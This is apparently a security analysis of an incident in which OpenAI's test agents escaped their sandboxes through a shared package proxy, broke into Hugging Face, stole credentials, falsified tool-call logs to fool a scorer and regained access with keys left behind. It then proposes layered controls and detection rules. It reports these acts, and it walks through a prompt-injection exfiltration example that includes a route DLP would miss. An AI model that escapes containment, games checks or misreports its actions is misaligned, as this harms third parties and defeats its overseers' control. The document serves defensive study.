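Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model separates likely attacks from everyday noise in security records. The system flagged the intrusion by linking several signals, which is the job of a SIEM, because no single record revealed it.

According to the notice of 16 July, the attack was detected "earlier this week", after the agents had spread through several internal clusters over the preceding weekend. Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests the weekend delayed its response, although the company does not say so. To contain the attack, it closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

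The attack may already have been fading. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators they had identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July. The investigators, who come from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, do not know why. Hugging Face's response ended the access, but it probably did not cause all of the drop in activity.

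At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored at another company. By the time they warned Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also seen the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Identifying the agents as OpenAI's required records from both companies and happened a week after the attack had ended.

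### Reconciling the dates and counts

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, dated from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The dates differ mostly because Hugging Face includes what the agents did from a poorly secured sandbox that someone else had rented from the cloud company Modal. The agents took over that sandbox before they entered Hugging Face's systems.

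noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily figures that support this explanation, with 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total, on 9 and 10 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face's servers first disclosed internal data at 04:38 on 11 July. The last recorded action came about two and a half days later, which matches the duration Hugging Face gives in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

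The other numbers measure different things. Wijk and colleagues count agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI counts what the agents reached, including 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (servers that process datasets) and four private code repositories. Hugging Face counts customer content and found that the agents had accessed five datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark or a related one. Fortune (2026) reports that in late July OpenAI also counted four accounts that the agents had broken into at four outside services other than Hugging Face.

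The accounts differ on the purpose of the attack. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI describes it in similar terms. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Their explanation has better evidence because they read the agents' recorded reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have. However, they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that those agents made mistakes.

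### The reach of an allowed service

On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine (VM) around its container tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection because they were outside that VM. Claude Cowork's original proxy lacked this protection because it ran inside Cowork's VM.

But OpenAI's controls limited only the connections that the sandbox made. Artifactory had its own internet connection, and the agent had Artifactory make the requests. Anthropic concluded from the Cowork leak that an allowlist entry permits every function available at a domain. An entry for a service that can make its own requests may also give the agent access to everything that service can contact.

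The remedy is to give the service an allowlist too. A package proxy normally needs to contact only a few known registries, so a firewall around it can block other destinations. OpenAI's timeline shows agents using Artifactory from 26 May to reach arbitrary outside hosts. Such a firewall should have prevented this even while the flaw was unknown. It would not have stopped agents from misusing a permitted registry, and attackers who also took over the firewall could have removed the restriction.

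Artifactory also connected the sandboxes to each other. Agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. The ordinary permissions for installing packages were enough to do this, so fixing the software's flaws would not have closed the channel, which is a storage channel in Lampson's classification. OpenAI could have closed it by giving each run a separate or read-only copy of the package store, though this would have used some extra storage and reduced speed somewhat.

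Sharing the service also made attribution harder. Traffic from a sandbox with its own exit can be traced to that sandbox, but many of OpenAI's runs used the same exit. Before the July rebuild they also used the same credential, so the credential alone was not enough to identify which run had made a request.

Anthropic was comparing its own code with established isolation software when it concluded that custom components are the ones likely to fail. Artifactory is an established commercial product, but JFrog built it to manage packages, and OpenAI used it as part of a security boundary. Its failure therefore does not clearly contradict Anthropic's view. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that the release notes for one version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Artifactory is also large and has many functions, so it is a poor fit for Anderson's requirement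 that a monitor be small.

### Authority to stop a run

OpenAI's account describes a failure of judgement, in which the on-call staff advised against stopping the run after the June alert. OpenAI does not say whether they could have ordered a stop, but its later promise to clarify who may pause an activity suggests that the authority was unclear too.

The delay on 19 July is better evidence that an alert alone does not stop agents, which can keep acting while people investigate. More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, agents gained full control of a server in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys. These actions were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

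OpenAI now aims for a system that monitors its models' reasoning to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff are expected to pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. If a similar rule had covered the alert of 19 July, the run would have been paused by about 13:00, before the secrets were read at 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline.

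A rule like this will stop some harmless work, and an hour is still far too slow to prevent a theft that takes one request. To prevent that, the proxy has to refuse the request as it arrives. A pause is useful against an intrusion that develops over hours, as this one did. About eleven and a half hours passed between the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data and the first command agents ran on its servers.

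Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, but the agents reached the internet again within about a day of the evaluations resuming on 7 July. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about but left Artifactory in the same position. Whoever can stop an agent therefore also needs to decide what must change before it restarts.

Ending a process also does not remove what it has written. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. To stop agents fully, a company also has to revoke their credentials and clear shared storage. It can practise this with a harmless agent by raising a test alert, timing how long the on-call person takes to halt the agent, and checking whether the agent's credentials still work afterwards.

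### Keeping the controls independent

OpenAI concludes that prevention, detection and mitigation each need several overlapping controls that do not rely on one another. An extra control adds less protection if it shares a weakness with an existing one, because both can fail together.

Artifactory was such a weakness in prevention. The agents got their software from it and communicated through it, and once they controlled it, it also gave them a route out and a place to store stolen credentials. Detection nearly had the same problem. The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, so the agents might have been able to interfere with the tool that had just detected them.

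The agents' own records were less reliable than the monitoring tool's. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, for example by replacing a command's real output. All the cases they found were small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer. Still, anyone who relies on an agent's log to investigate an incident should check it against records the agent cannot change. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a separate tool that monitored the infrastructure.

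Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

The controls cannot be completely independent, since a responder normally stops an agent because something has detected it. But an organisation can avoid a design in which the failure of one control disables the others. A standing limit on outgoing traffic helps because it works even when detection misses the attack.

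### OpenAI's planned limits

OpenAI's plan covers both the network and the machines on which agents run their code. It describes many of the measures as changes already made, though some of the wording shows the work was still under way.

| Measure | What it responds to | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound access only to approved destinations, with limits on indirect routes through shared services | Artifactory could reach sites that the agents could not | An approved service may have an unknown flaw |
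| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs, except through a cached web service | Agents used a package service as a general route to the internet | Agents may misuse the cached service |
| Firewalls and gateways that a run or a compromised service cannot change | On 19 July, agents created new public entry points in OpenAI's cloud | Stolen administrator credentials might still allow changes |
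| Code runs in virtual machines, with separate network limits at the sandbox and the cluster | Agents got out of their containers | Both sets of limits may permit the same faulty service |

The cached web service needs particular care. In May, agents in a different research project used credentials they had found exposed online to create repositories on Hugging Face through an earlier configuration of such a service. One agent then set up a web proxy there. A cache that only retrieves pages is much safer than one that forwards uploads, but even retrieval can leak data in the requested address.

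OpenAI also plans to monitor approved connections for intrusions, exfiltration and unusual volumes of data, and to test the boundaries regularly with its own models. The plan contains no results from such tests.

### Whether production guardrails would have caught it

OpenAI says the safeguards it gives customers would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. In its preliminary tests, the classifiers flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work. When models ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. A second model, which reviews risky actions in Codex before they run, flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested.

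These results suggest that an ordinary Codex user would be less likely to see an attack like this one, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, although they also think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions.

The classifier result also tells us little about whether the filter would notice an agent that starts on an office task and then attacks a server to finish it. ExploitGym openly asks for exploits, so a filter for dangerous cyber work ought to flag it. The reduction of more than 99% is more relevant, but a hundredfold drop from 700 attacking agents would still leave seven. The real number might have been zero, since the agents depended on each other's discoveries, or one capable agent might have been enough to find a way out.

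OpenAI also says that its new monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not stop the agents, so how much the extra warning would have helped depends on the new rule about pausing.

### What applies to an ordinary company

Most companies will never run agents under the conditions of this incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, gave some of them far more computing time than its products allow, and removed the filters that would normally intervene. The main model was a research prototype, and Wijk and colleagues attribute only about 5% of the agents involved to GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore cannot show how often a customer's coding agent would try to escape.

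Some of the behaviour began outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. Its sandbox blocked the internet, so it tried to reach the files by attacking Artifactory. The attempt failed, and the agent did not have the usual product safeguards. But it is ordinary for an office task to include a link that the agent cannot open, so a company should expect its agents to look for other routes when a proxy refuses a connection. Codex did this on a small scale when EDR blocked its download tool.

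The weaknesses in the network are also ordinary. A company that gives its agents a package proxy can check what the proxy may contact, whether all agents share one login, and whether one agent can leave files for another. These checks don't depend on how likely the model is to misbehave, and fixing the weaknesses they find would also help against a malicious package or a human intruder.

A company may also be attacked by another organisation's agents, as Hugging Face was, and have no control over that organisation's safeguards. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, then collected many more inside Hugging Face's systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the familiar measures of giving accounts as few permissions as possible, using credentials that expire quickly, and monitoring the accounts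 that programs use. Quick expiry would have made the credentials in the dataset less useful, but not those that the agents took from running servers and used within hours.

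## Combining the controls: one request followed through all of them

OpenAI's agents got out through a package server that every run shared, so one weak component undermined several controls. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design in which a second limit should hold when the first fails. The design covers agents that maintain Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that Kubernetes manages together), for example by investigating errors and restarting programs. The paper assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and identifies what the agent can still reach.

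### A design for Kubernetes

The agent and the code it writes run in separate places, and the network rules for both start by refusing all traffic. The paper then adds a few exceptions:

- The agent may contact the cluster's DNS server, a gateway and one hostname belonging to the model's provider.
- Sandboxes for generated code usually have no route out of the cluster. They hold no Kubernetes credentials and run under gVisor or in a small virtual machine.
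- To read a log or restart a program, the agent asks the gateway, which checks the request against its rules. A tool server behind the gateway holds the real credential and carries out the action.
- If code in a sandbox needs the internet, its traffic goes through an inspecting proxy, and a person has to approve it.

The gateway checks a tool's arguments as well as its name, because changing the number of running copies of a program is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the program down. A person's approval applies only to the exact tool and arguments they saw, and it expires.

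A standard Kubernetes NetworkPolicy cannot filter by hostname. Google's and Microsoft's managed Kubernetes services offer rules that can. On Amazon's service, the customer has to install Cilium, an open-source network tool, or force traffic through a proxy. Cilium applies a hostname rule by reading DNS replies and allowing traffic to the addresses in them, so another site at the same address may be reachable.

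The paper's sample rule has two gaps. First, it lets the agent look up any name, so data can leave through DNS. Restricting lookups to trusted DNS servers, as NVIDIA recommends, would not close this gap, because those servers would normally forward a made-up name, as Cloudflare's would. The rule should allow only the names the agent needs. Second, it permits a hostname shared by all customers of Amazon's model service in that region without checking whose account a request uses, a gap that Claude Cowork's proxy also had.

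The design is only a proposal. Podala Narasimha reports no attack success rates, delays or costs, and no attempt by testers to break the design. A table in the paper assigns at least two layers of defence to each of ten threats, but the assignments are the author's judgement. In two of the paper's examples, the layers may not work together as described.

In the first case, a planted log entry contains an instruction for the agent to reduce a checkout service to zero copies. If the gateway doesn't block the request, a rule at the Kubernetes API server, which receives all changes to the cluster, should. But the sample rule covers only accounts in the agents' part of the cluster. This request would arrive under the tool server's account, which belongs to another part, so the rule as printed would probably let it through. The paper says elsewhere that such rules should cover the tools' accounts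 too, so extending the sample rule to them is a simple fix once someone notices the problem.

In the second, a sensor called Tetragon kills any process in a sandbox that opens a Kubernetes credential file. Tetragon watches the host's kernel, so, like EDR on the host, it may not detect an attempt made inside gVisor or a virtual machine. A missed attempt does no harm here because the sandbox contains no such file, but the stronger isolation may have removed a layer of defense that the paper counts.

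The paper suggests a test that should find both faults. A tester turns off the controls that would act first, repeats the attack and checks whether the next control stops it on its own.

### Official and industry guidance

NVIDIA's security testers say three controls are mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the project folder, and blocking all changes to the agent's configuration files. They recommend six more:

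- blocking reads outside the project folder
- putting the whole code editor and everything it starts in the sandbox
- giving the sandbox its own kernel
- asking for approval every time an action breaks the isolation rules, not only the first time
- injecting secrets so that the agent never holds them
- clearing out old sandboxes, which can accumulate code and passwords

With only the mandatory controls, an agent could still read a developer's SSH keys and send them to an approved host. An organisation that must allow a shared service such as GitHub should therefore also treat the limit on what the agent can read and secret injection as mandatory.

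The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives broader guidance. Its 30 pages contain more than 100 recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The recommendations include overlapping controls, separate monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs, and a ban on agents writing to those logs. The guidance tells organisations to manage AI security within their existing security frameworks and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

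The guidance does not rank its recommendations, so a small security team gets little help in deciding where to start. The agencies also want DLP "specifically tuned to AI agent behaviours" but do not explain how to tune it. One possibility is to add up what an agent sends over a whole session. They list network egress among the actions that may need a person's approval, along with resetting systems and deleting critical records. A coding agent that downloads hundreds of packages would generate too many requests for anyone to read carefully, so it is more practical to require approval only for new destinations.

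OpenAI's own staff work roughly this way. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a proxy that allows expected domains, blocks some others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches return only pages from OpenAI's cache. Codex must also log in through OpenAI's company workspace, so that its activity appears in the company's records.

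The published sample allows every address under openai.com. The login rule covers Codex itself, so it would presumably not stop a script in the sandbox from calling OpenAI's public API with a stranger's API key. The outcome of the second attempt below depends on whether the proxy checks the account as well as the host.

### Three attempts to send a file

In this invented example, a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox on a Linux server. All traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through a proxy on another machine, which decrypts it and applies DLP rules. The sandbox shares the server's kernel, so an EDR sensor on the server can record the sandbox's processes. Dana, a developer, asks the agent to repair a script and upload the test results to `files.example`, a file-sharing service with many corporate customers. The agent opens a documentation page that contains hidden instructions to send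 out `customers.csv`, a file in the project folder.

At 10:14 the agent tries to send the file to `drop.example` with `curl`. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so `curl` requests a connection through the proxy. The hostname is not on the allowlist, so the proxy refuses the connection before `curl` sends any of the file, and the DLP rules have no file content to inspect.

At 10:16 the agent tries to upload the file to `files.example` with an API key from the hostile page. The hostname is approved, but the proxy also decrypts the request and checks the key. It accepts only the placeholder it issued for this session, so it refuses the upload without needing to know who owns the other key. A proxy that checked only hostnames would have sent the file to the attacker's account.

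**An approved host with the company's account.** At 10:19 the agent uses the placeholder key with the correct destination and account. But the hidden instructions name a shared folder that an outside contractor can open, and the attacker has taken over the contractor's login. DLP, now the main obstacle, recognises the customer records in the plain file and blocks the upload. If the agent had first put the file in an encrypted archive, DLP would probably have missed the records, and the proxy would have added the real key and forwarded the request.

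| Control | Unlisted host | Approved host, stranger's account | Approved host, company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Blocks every route except the proxy | Blocks every route except the proxy | Blocks every route except the proxy |
| Proxy | Refuses the hostname | Refuses the key | Accepts the host and account; forwards the file if DLP finds nothing |
| DLP | Receives no content | Could also flag the file, but the proxy has already refused | Blocks the plain file; probably misses an encrypted copy |
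| EDR | Records that `curl` opened the file and contacted the proxy | Records the same steps | Records the same steps, and any program that encrypted the file |
| SIEM | Stores the refusal and the file read | Links both attempts to one session and raises an alert | Links the upload to the earlier refusals |

The proxy could reduce the remaining risk by holding any upload to a folder that outsiders can open until somebody approves it. The approver needs to see Dana's request, the file's name, the folder and who can open it, because the upload looks normal from the hostname and account alone.

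Suppose instead that Dana had asked the agent to send the customer file to the contractor. The upload would be byte-for-byte identical. No technical control in this example can determine whether the company wants the contractor to have the file. Dana's approval might not be enough either, because an attacker can deceive an employee, as in Anthropic's February exercise. A second person should therefore approve transfers of customer data.

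### Records that can be joined

The SIEM can connect these events only if the records share enough information. This is how the second attempt might look.

| Field | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dana's account | The company's login system |
| Agent | `release-agent`, version 14 | The program that starts the session |
| Session | `s-7041` | The program that starts the session |
| Process | `curl`, process 3182, started at 10:16:04 on server 12 | EDR |
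| Tool call | Call 27, a shell command | The agent's OpenTelemetry export |
| Destination | `files.example`, with an unrecognised key | Proxy |
| Verdict | Refused because of the account | Proxy |

Each record also needs a timestamp, and all the machines need accurate clocks. If the proxy's clock is five seconds slow, the upload may appear to come before the command that caused it.

The user and the agent need separate fields because an agent often acts under a user's account. Podala Narasimha suggests access tokens that name both, with the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. The service that receives the request can then limit the agent to what the user may do, and its log shows both identities.

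No single control can fill in every field. The EDR records the process but usually not the session, while the proxy records the session but not the process. The program that starts the sandbox can link the two by recording which container belongs to session `s-7041`, because an EDR sensor that supports containers can include the container's identifier with each process. The program should also give the session its own proxy login. A session number supplied by the agent is much less useful, since a hijacked agent could supply another session's number.

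Matching a tool call to a process is harder. If only one command was running when the upload began, the time is enough to identify it. If several were running, an analyst may have to use the process tree, and a program that an earlier command left running can still be mistaken for part of a later one. The operating system reuses process numbers, and the same process can have one number inside a container and another outside, so the record should also include the machine and start time.

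Podala Narasimha notes that there are no common standards for tool permission requests or for passing a user's identity through a chain of agents. An organisation that buys its agent, proxy and EDR from different companies will probably have to translate between their field names itself.

When OpenAI's endpoint security tool flags unusual activity by Codex, an AI triage agent reads the combined records of the user's request, the tool calls, the approvals and the proxy's decisions. It then tells the security team whether the activity looks like normal behaviour, a harmless mistake or a real problem. OpenAI gives no error rate for these assessments. Because the logs can contain text from a hostile web page, the triage agent could also be exposed to prompt injection, so it should not be able to close a serious alert alone.

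### Two detection rules

The first rule looks for an agent that keeps trying to send data after a refusal. It raises an alert when all of these happen in one session within ten minutes:

1. A process opens a file that the company has marked as sensitive.
2. The proxy refuses a connection or request.
3. The agent tries to upload something to a different host or with a different account.

In the example, the rule matches at 10:16, three minutes before the most dangerous attempt. Pausing the session automatically would prevent that attempt, which DLP might have missed. The second condition has to include refused downloads because the proxy blocks an unlisted host before it can determine whether the request is an upload or a download. The third condition counts only uploads, so an agent that tries another download site, as Codex did in Sophos' data, does not trigger the rule.

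The second rule compares the proxy's log with the agent's and raises an alert if the proxy recorded an upload when the agent's log shows no tool call running. It ignores requests to the model's provider, which the agent makes between tool calls. An unexplained upload may come from a background program or from an agent that has falsified its log, as OpenAI's agents sometimes did. The rule follows the recommendation of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to check agents' reports against independent records. Many agents log a tool call only when it finishes, so the SIEM has to wait before deciding that the call is missing. The rule is therefore too slow to stop an upload, but it helps an investigation.

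Detection works in this example partly because the agent's first two attempts failed. An attacker who starts with the third attempt, in an ordinary tool call, triggers neither rule.

### An alert for missing logs

Both rules also fail without warning if a log stops arriving. When a session starts, the sandbox should send the SIEM a record confirming that isolation is on. The proxy, the EDR sensor and the agent's exporter should then each send a short status message every minute. If any of them sends nothing for three minutes while the session is open, the SIEM alerts the on-call team. If the sandbox's confirmation is missing, the SIEM should raise an alert immediately. These checks would have revealed GitLab's silent fallback without anyone searching the job logs.

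The status messages must not depend on agent activity, because an agent may normally make no tool calls for 20 minutes while it waits for a test to finish. The SIEM can fail as well, so a separate system should regularly send it a harmless test event and notify somebody by another route if the event doesn't produce an alert.

The agencies recommend keeping agents in an environment where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. In the example, the proxy and EDR can send their records directly to the SIEM. The agent's own export is easier to interfere with than those records.

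### Who may stop the session

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations in July to have mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents. The joint guidance goes further, recommending rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

The company could let the SIEM pause a session when the first detection rule matches. A pause closes the session's exit and freezes its processes but keeps its files, so a false alarm delays Dana but doesn't lose any work. Any on-call analyst should be able to make the stop permanent without first finding the agent's owner. Dana should also be able to stop the session. Restarting needs more care, so the company could require both the analyst and the owner to agree. IT Brew reports that Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the technology firm Avanade, does not allow an agent to go live without a named person to contact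 if it breaks. He says companies often have no real answer when he asks who that person is.

Podala Narasimha describes a "kill switch" that cancels the agent's credentials, ends its gateway sessions, cuts it off from the network and shuts down every running copy. He argues that cancelling the agent's identity is enough even if the process survives, because every action has to go through the gateway. That is true only if the agent has not obtained other credentials or left a program running elsewhere. OpenAI's agents, for example, had left keys in shared storage.

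### When controls fail together

If three controls each miss 10% of attacks, multiplying their miss rates gives a combined rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one attack in a thousand. This calculation assumes that the controls fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explicitly makes the same assumption when it multiplies the failure rates of AI safety techniques.

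*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper about protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a formula for two barriers that can also fail from a common cause. Extended to three controls, it is:

P = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃

Here *c* is the chance that a shared fault disables all three controls, and each *q* is one control's chance of missing an attack when that fault is absent. If the shared fault occurs in 5% of cases and each control otherwise misses 10% of attacks, then P = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095. About 5.1% of attacks get through, roughly 50 times as many as with independent controls. Almost all of these get through because of the shared fault, so lowering the individual miss rates would barely change the total.

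| Arrangement | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent controls | 0.1% |
| Three controls with a shared fault in 5% of cases | 5.1% |
| A fourth control with the same shared fault | 5.0% |
| Three controls with the shared fault in 2.5% of cases | 2.6% |
| A fourth control, independent of the other three and of the shared fault | 0.5% |

These figures are invented, but Dana's company has a shared fault of this kind. If the sandbox fails to start and the agent runs with a direct internet connection, its requests can bypass the proxy, and with it the allowlist, the account check, DLP and the session label. The sandbox makes those controls more useful by sending them all the traffic, but this also makes them depend on it. EDR would still work, as would a firewall outside the server that permits outgoing traffic only from the proxy. OpenAI's advice to use controls that do not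 rely on one another applies here, and the table suggests that even a mediocre independent control adds more protection than another good one that depends on the same proxy.

Controls can also fail together without sharing a component. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an earlier test of seven layers of defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure, both layers tended to miss the same attacks, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Many of these correlations weakened when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, possibly because hard attacks get past several defences at once. The test covered one model and one attacker, and none of the layers controlled network traffic or monitored a computer, so its figures cannot show how strongly the failures of a proxy and an EDR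 sensor would be correlated.

An attacker also chooses which attack to use, and the 10% figure is only an average. An upload to an approved host with the company's own account passes the destination and account checks every time, so adding a second allowlist would not help stop it.

### Which control comes first

Security specialists disagree about where an organisation should begin. NVIDIA's testers treat operating-system limits as the main control because these cover every program an agent starts. A sandbox also protects files from deletion, which network rules cannot do. NVIDIA has an interest in this view because it makes the OpenShell sandbox. IT Brew reports that in September 2026 the company also announced an open-source agent safety platform that includes restricted workspaces.

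*Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents* (Abrams, 2026) gives priority to network controls. Microsegmentation divides a network into small parts and permits only the connections each program needs. Abrams argues that rate limits and similar obstacles only delay an attacker with unlimited patience, so a path an agent does not need should not exist. He is a product marketing manager at Akamai, which sells the segmentation product he recommends.

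His argument is strong for Dana's first attempt. Network rules outside the server would have stopped it even if the sandbox had failed, and the agent could not have changed them without an administrator's credentials. The argument is much weaker for the third attempt, because the company needs the path to `files.example`. Abrams calls rules based on process identity a "silver bullet" for attacks that combine permitted tools, such as reading customer records with one and emailing them with another. But both tools in that example are authorised to make their own connections, and the agent carries the data between them. To prevent such an attack, the company would have to keep the two tools in separate agents or require approval for the email.

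Octopus Deploy argues that whether an agent needs a sandbox depends on the kind of agent. A sandbox makes sense for a local agent, which has access to a developer's files, commands and passwords. A shared agent does one job for many people through a small set of tools, which are ordinary web services that a company can secure with its existing policies. Octopus says the term "sandbox" has little meaning for these agents. It sells deployment software and says shared agents fit its core product closely, so it benefits if companies treat them like any other application.

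This argument is persuasive for an agent that can only look up an order and draft a reply, because there is no arbitrary code to confine. The most important decision is which orders the lookup tool may return. The argument no longer holds when a tool runs code the model has written. Octopus's own examples, from OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS among others, run such code in sandboxes. Meghan Hollis of Gartner, who told IT Brew that companies have been building isolated environments "for decades", likewise regards segmentation and firewall rules as a way to make a sandbox, not as a reason to do without one.

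The six agencies, which sell none of these products, also want AI security to remain part of ordinary security work, but they warn that rules designed for people do not always suit agents. In one of their scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action. Narrower permissions, a familiar measure, would have limited the damage. Detecting that the agent was acting for an attacker would have required records of what it had read and been asked to do.

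Which control a company should set up first depends mostly on where its agents run. On a developer's laptop, refusing all unknown traffic at the company's firewall would also cut off the developer, so the sandbox has to come first to separate the agent's connections from everything else. On a server that runs only agents, the company can block outgoing traffic from the whole machine in an afternoon, and the block will hold even if the sandbox later fails to start. For a shared agent that cannot run code, the first week is best spent on the permissions of its tools.
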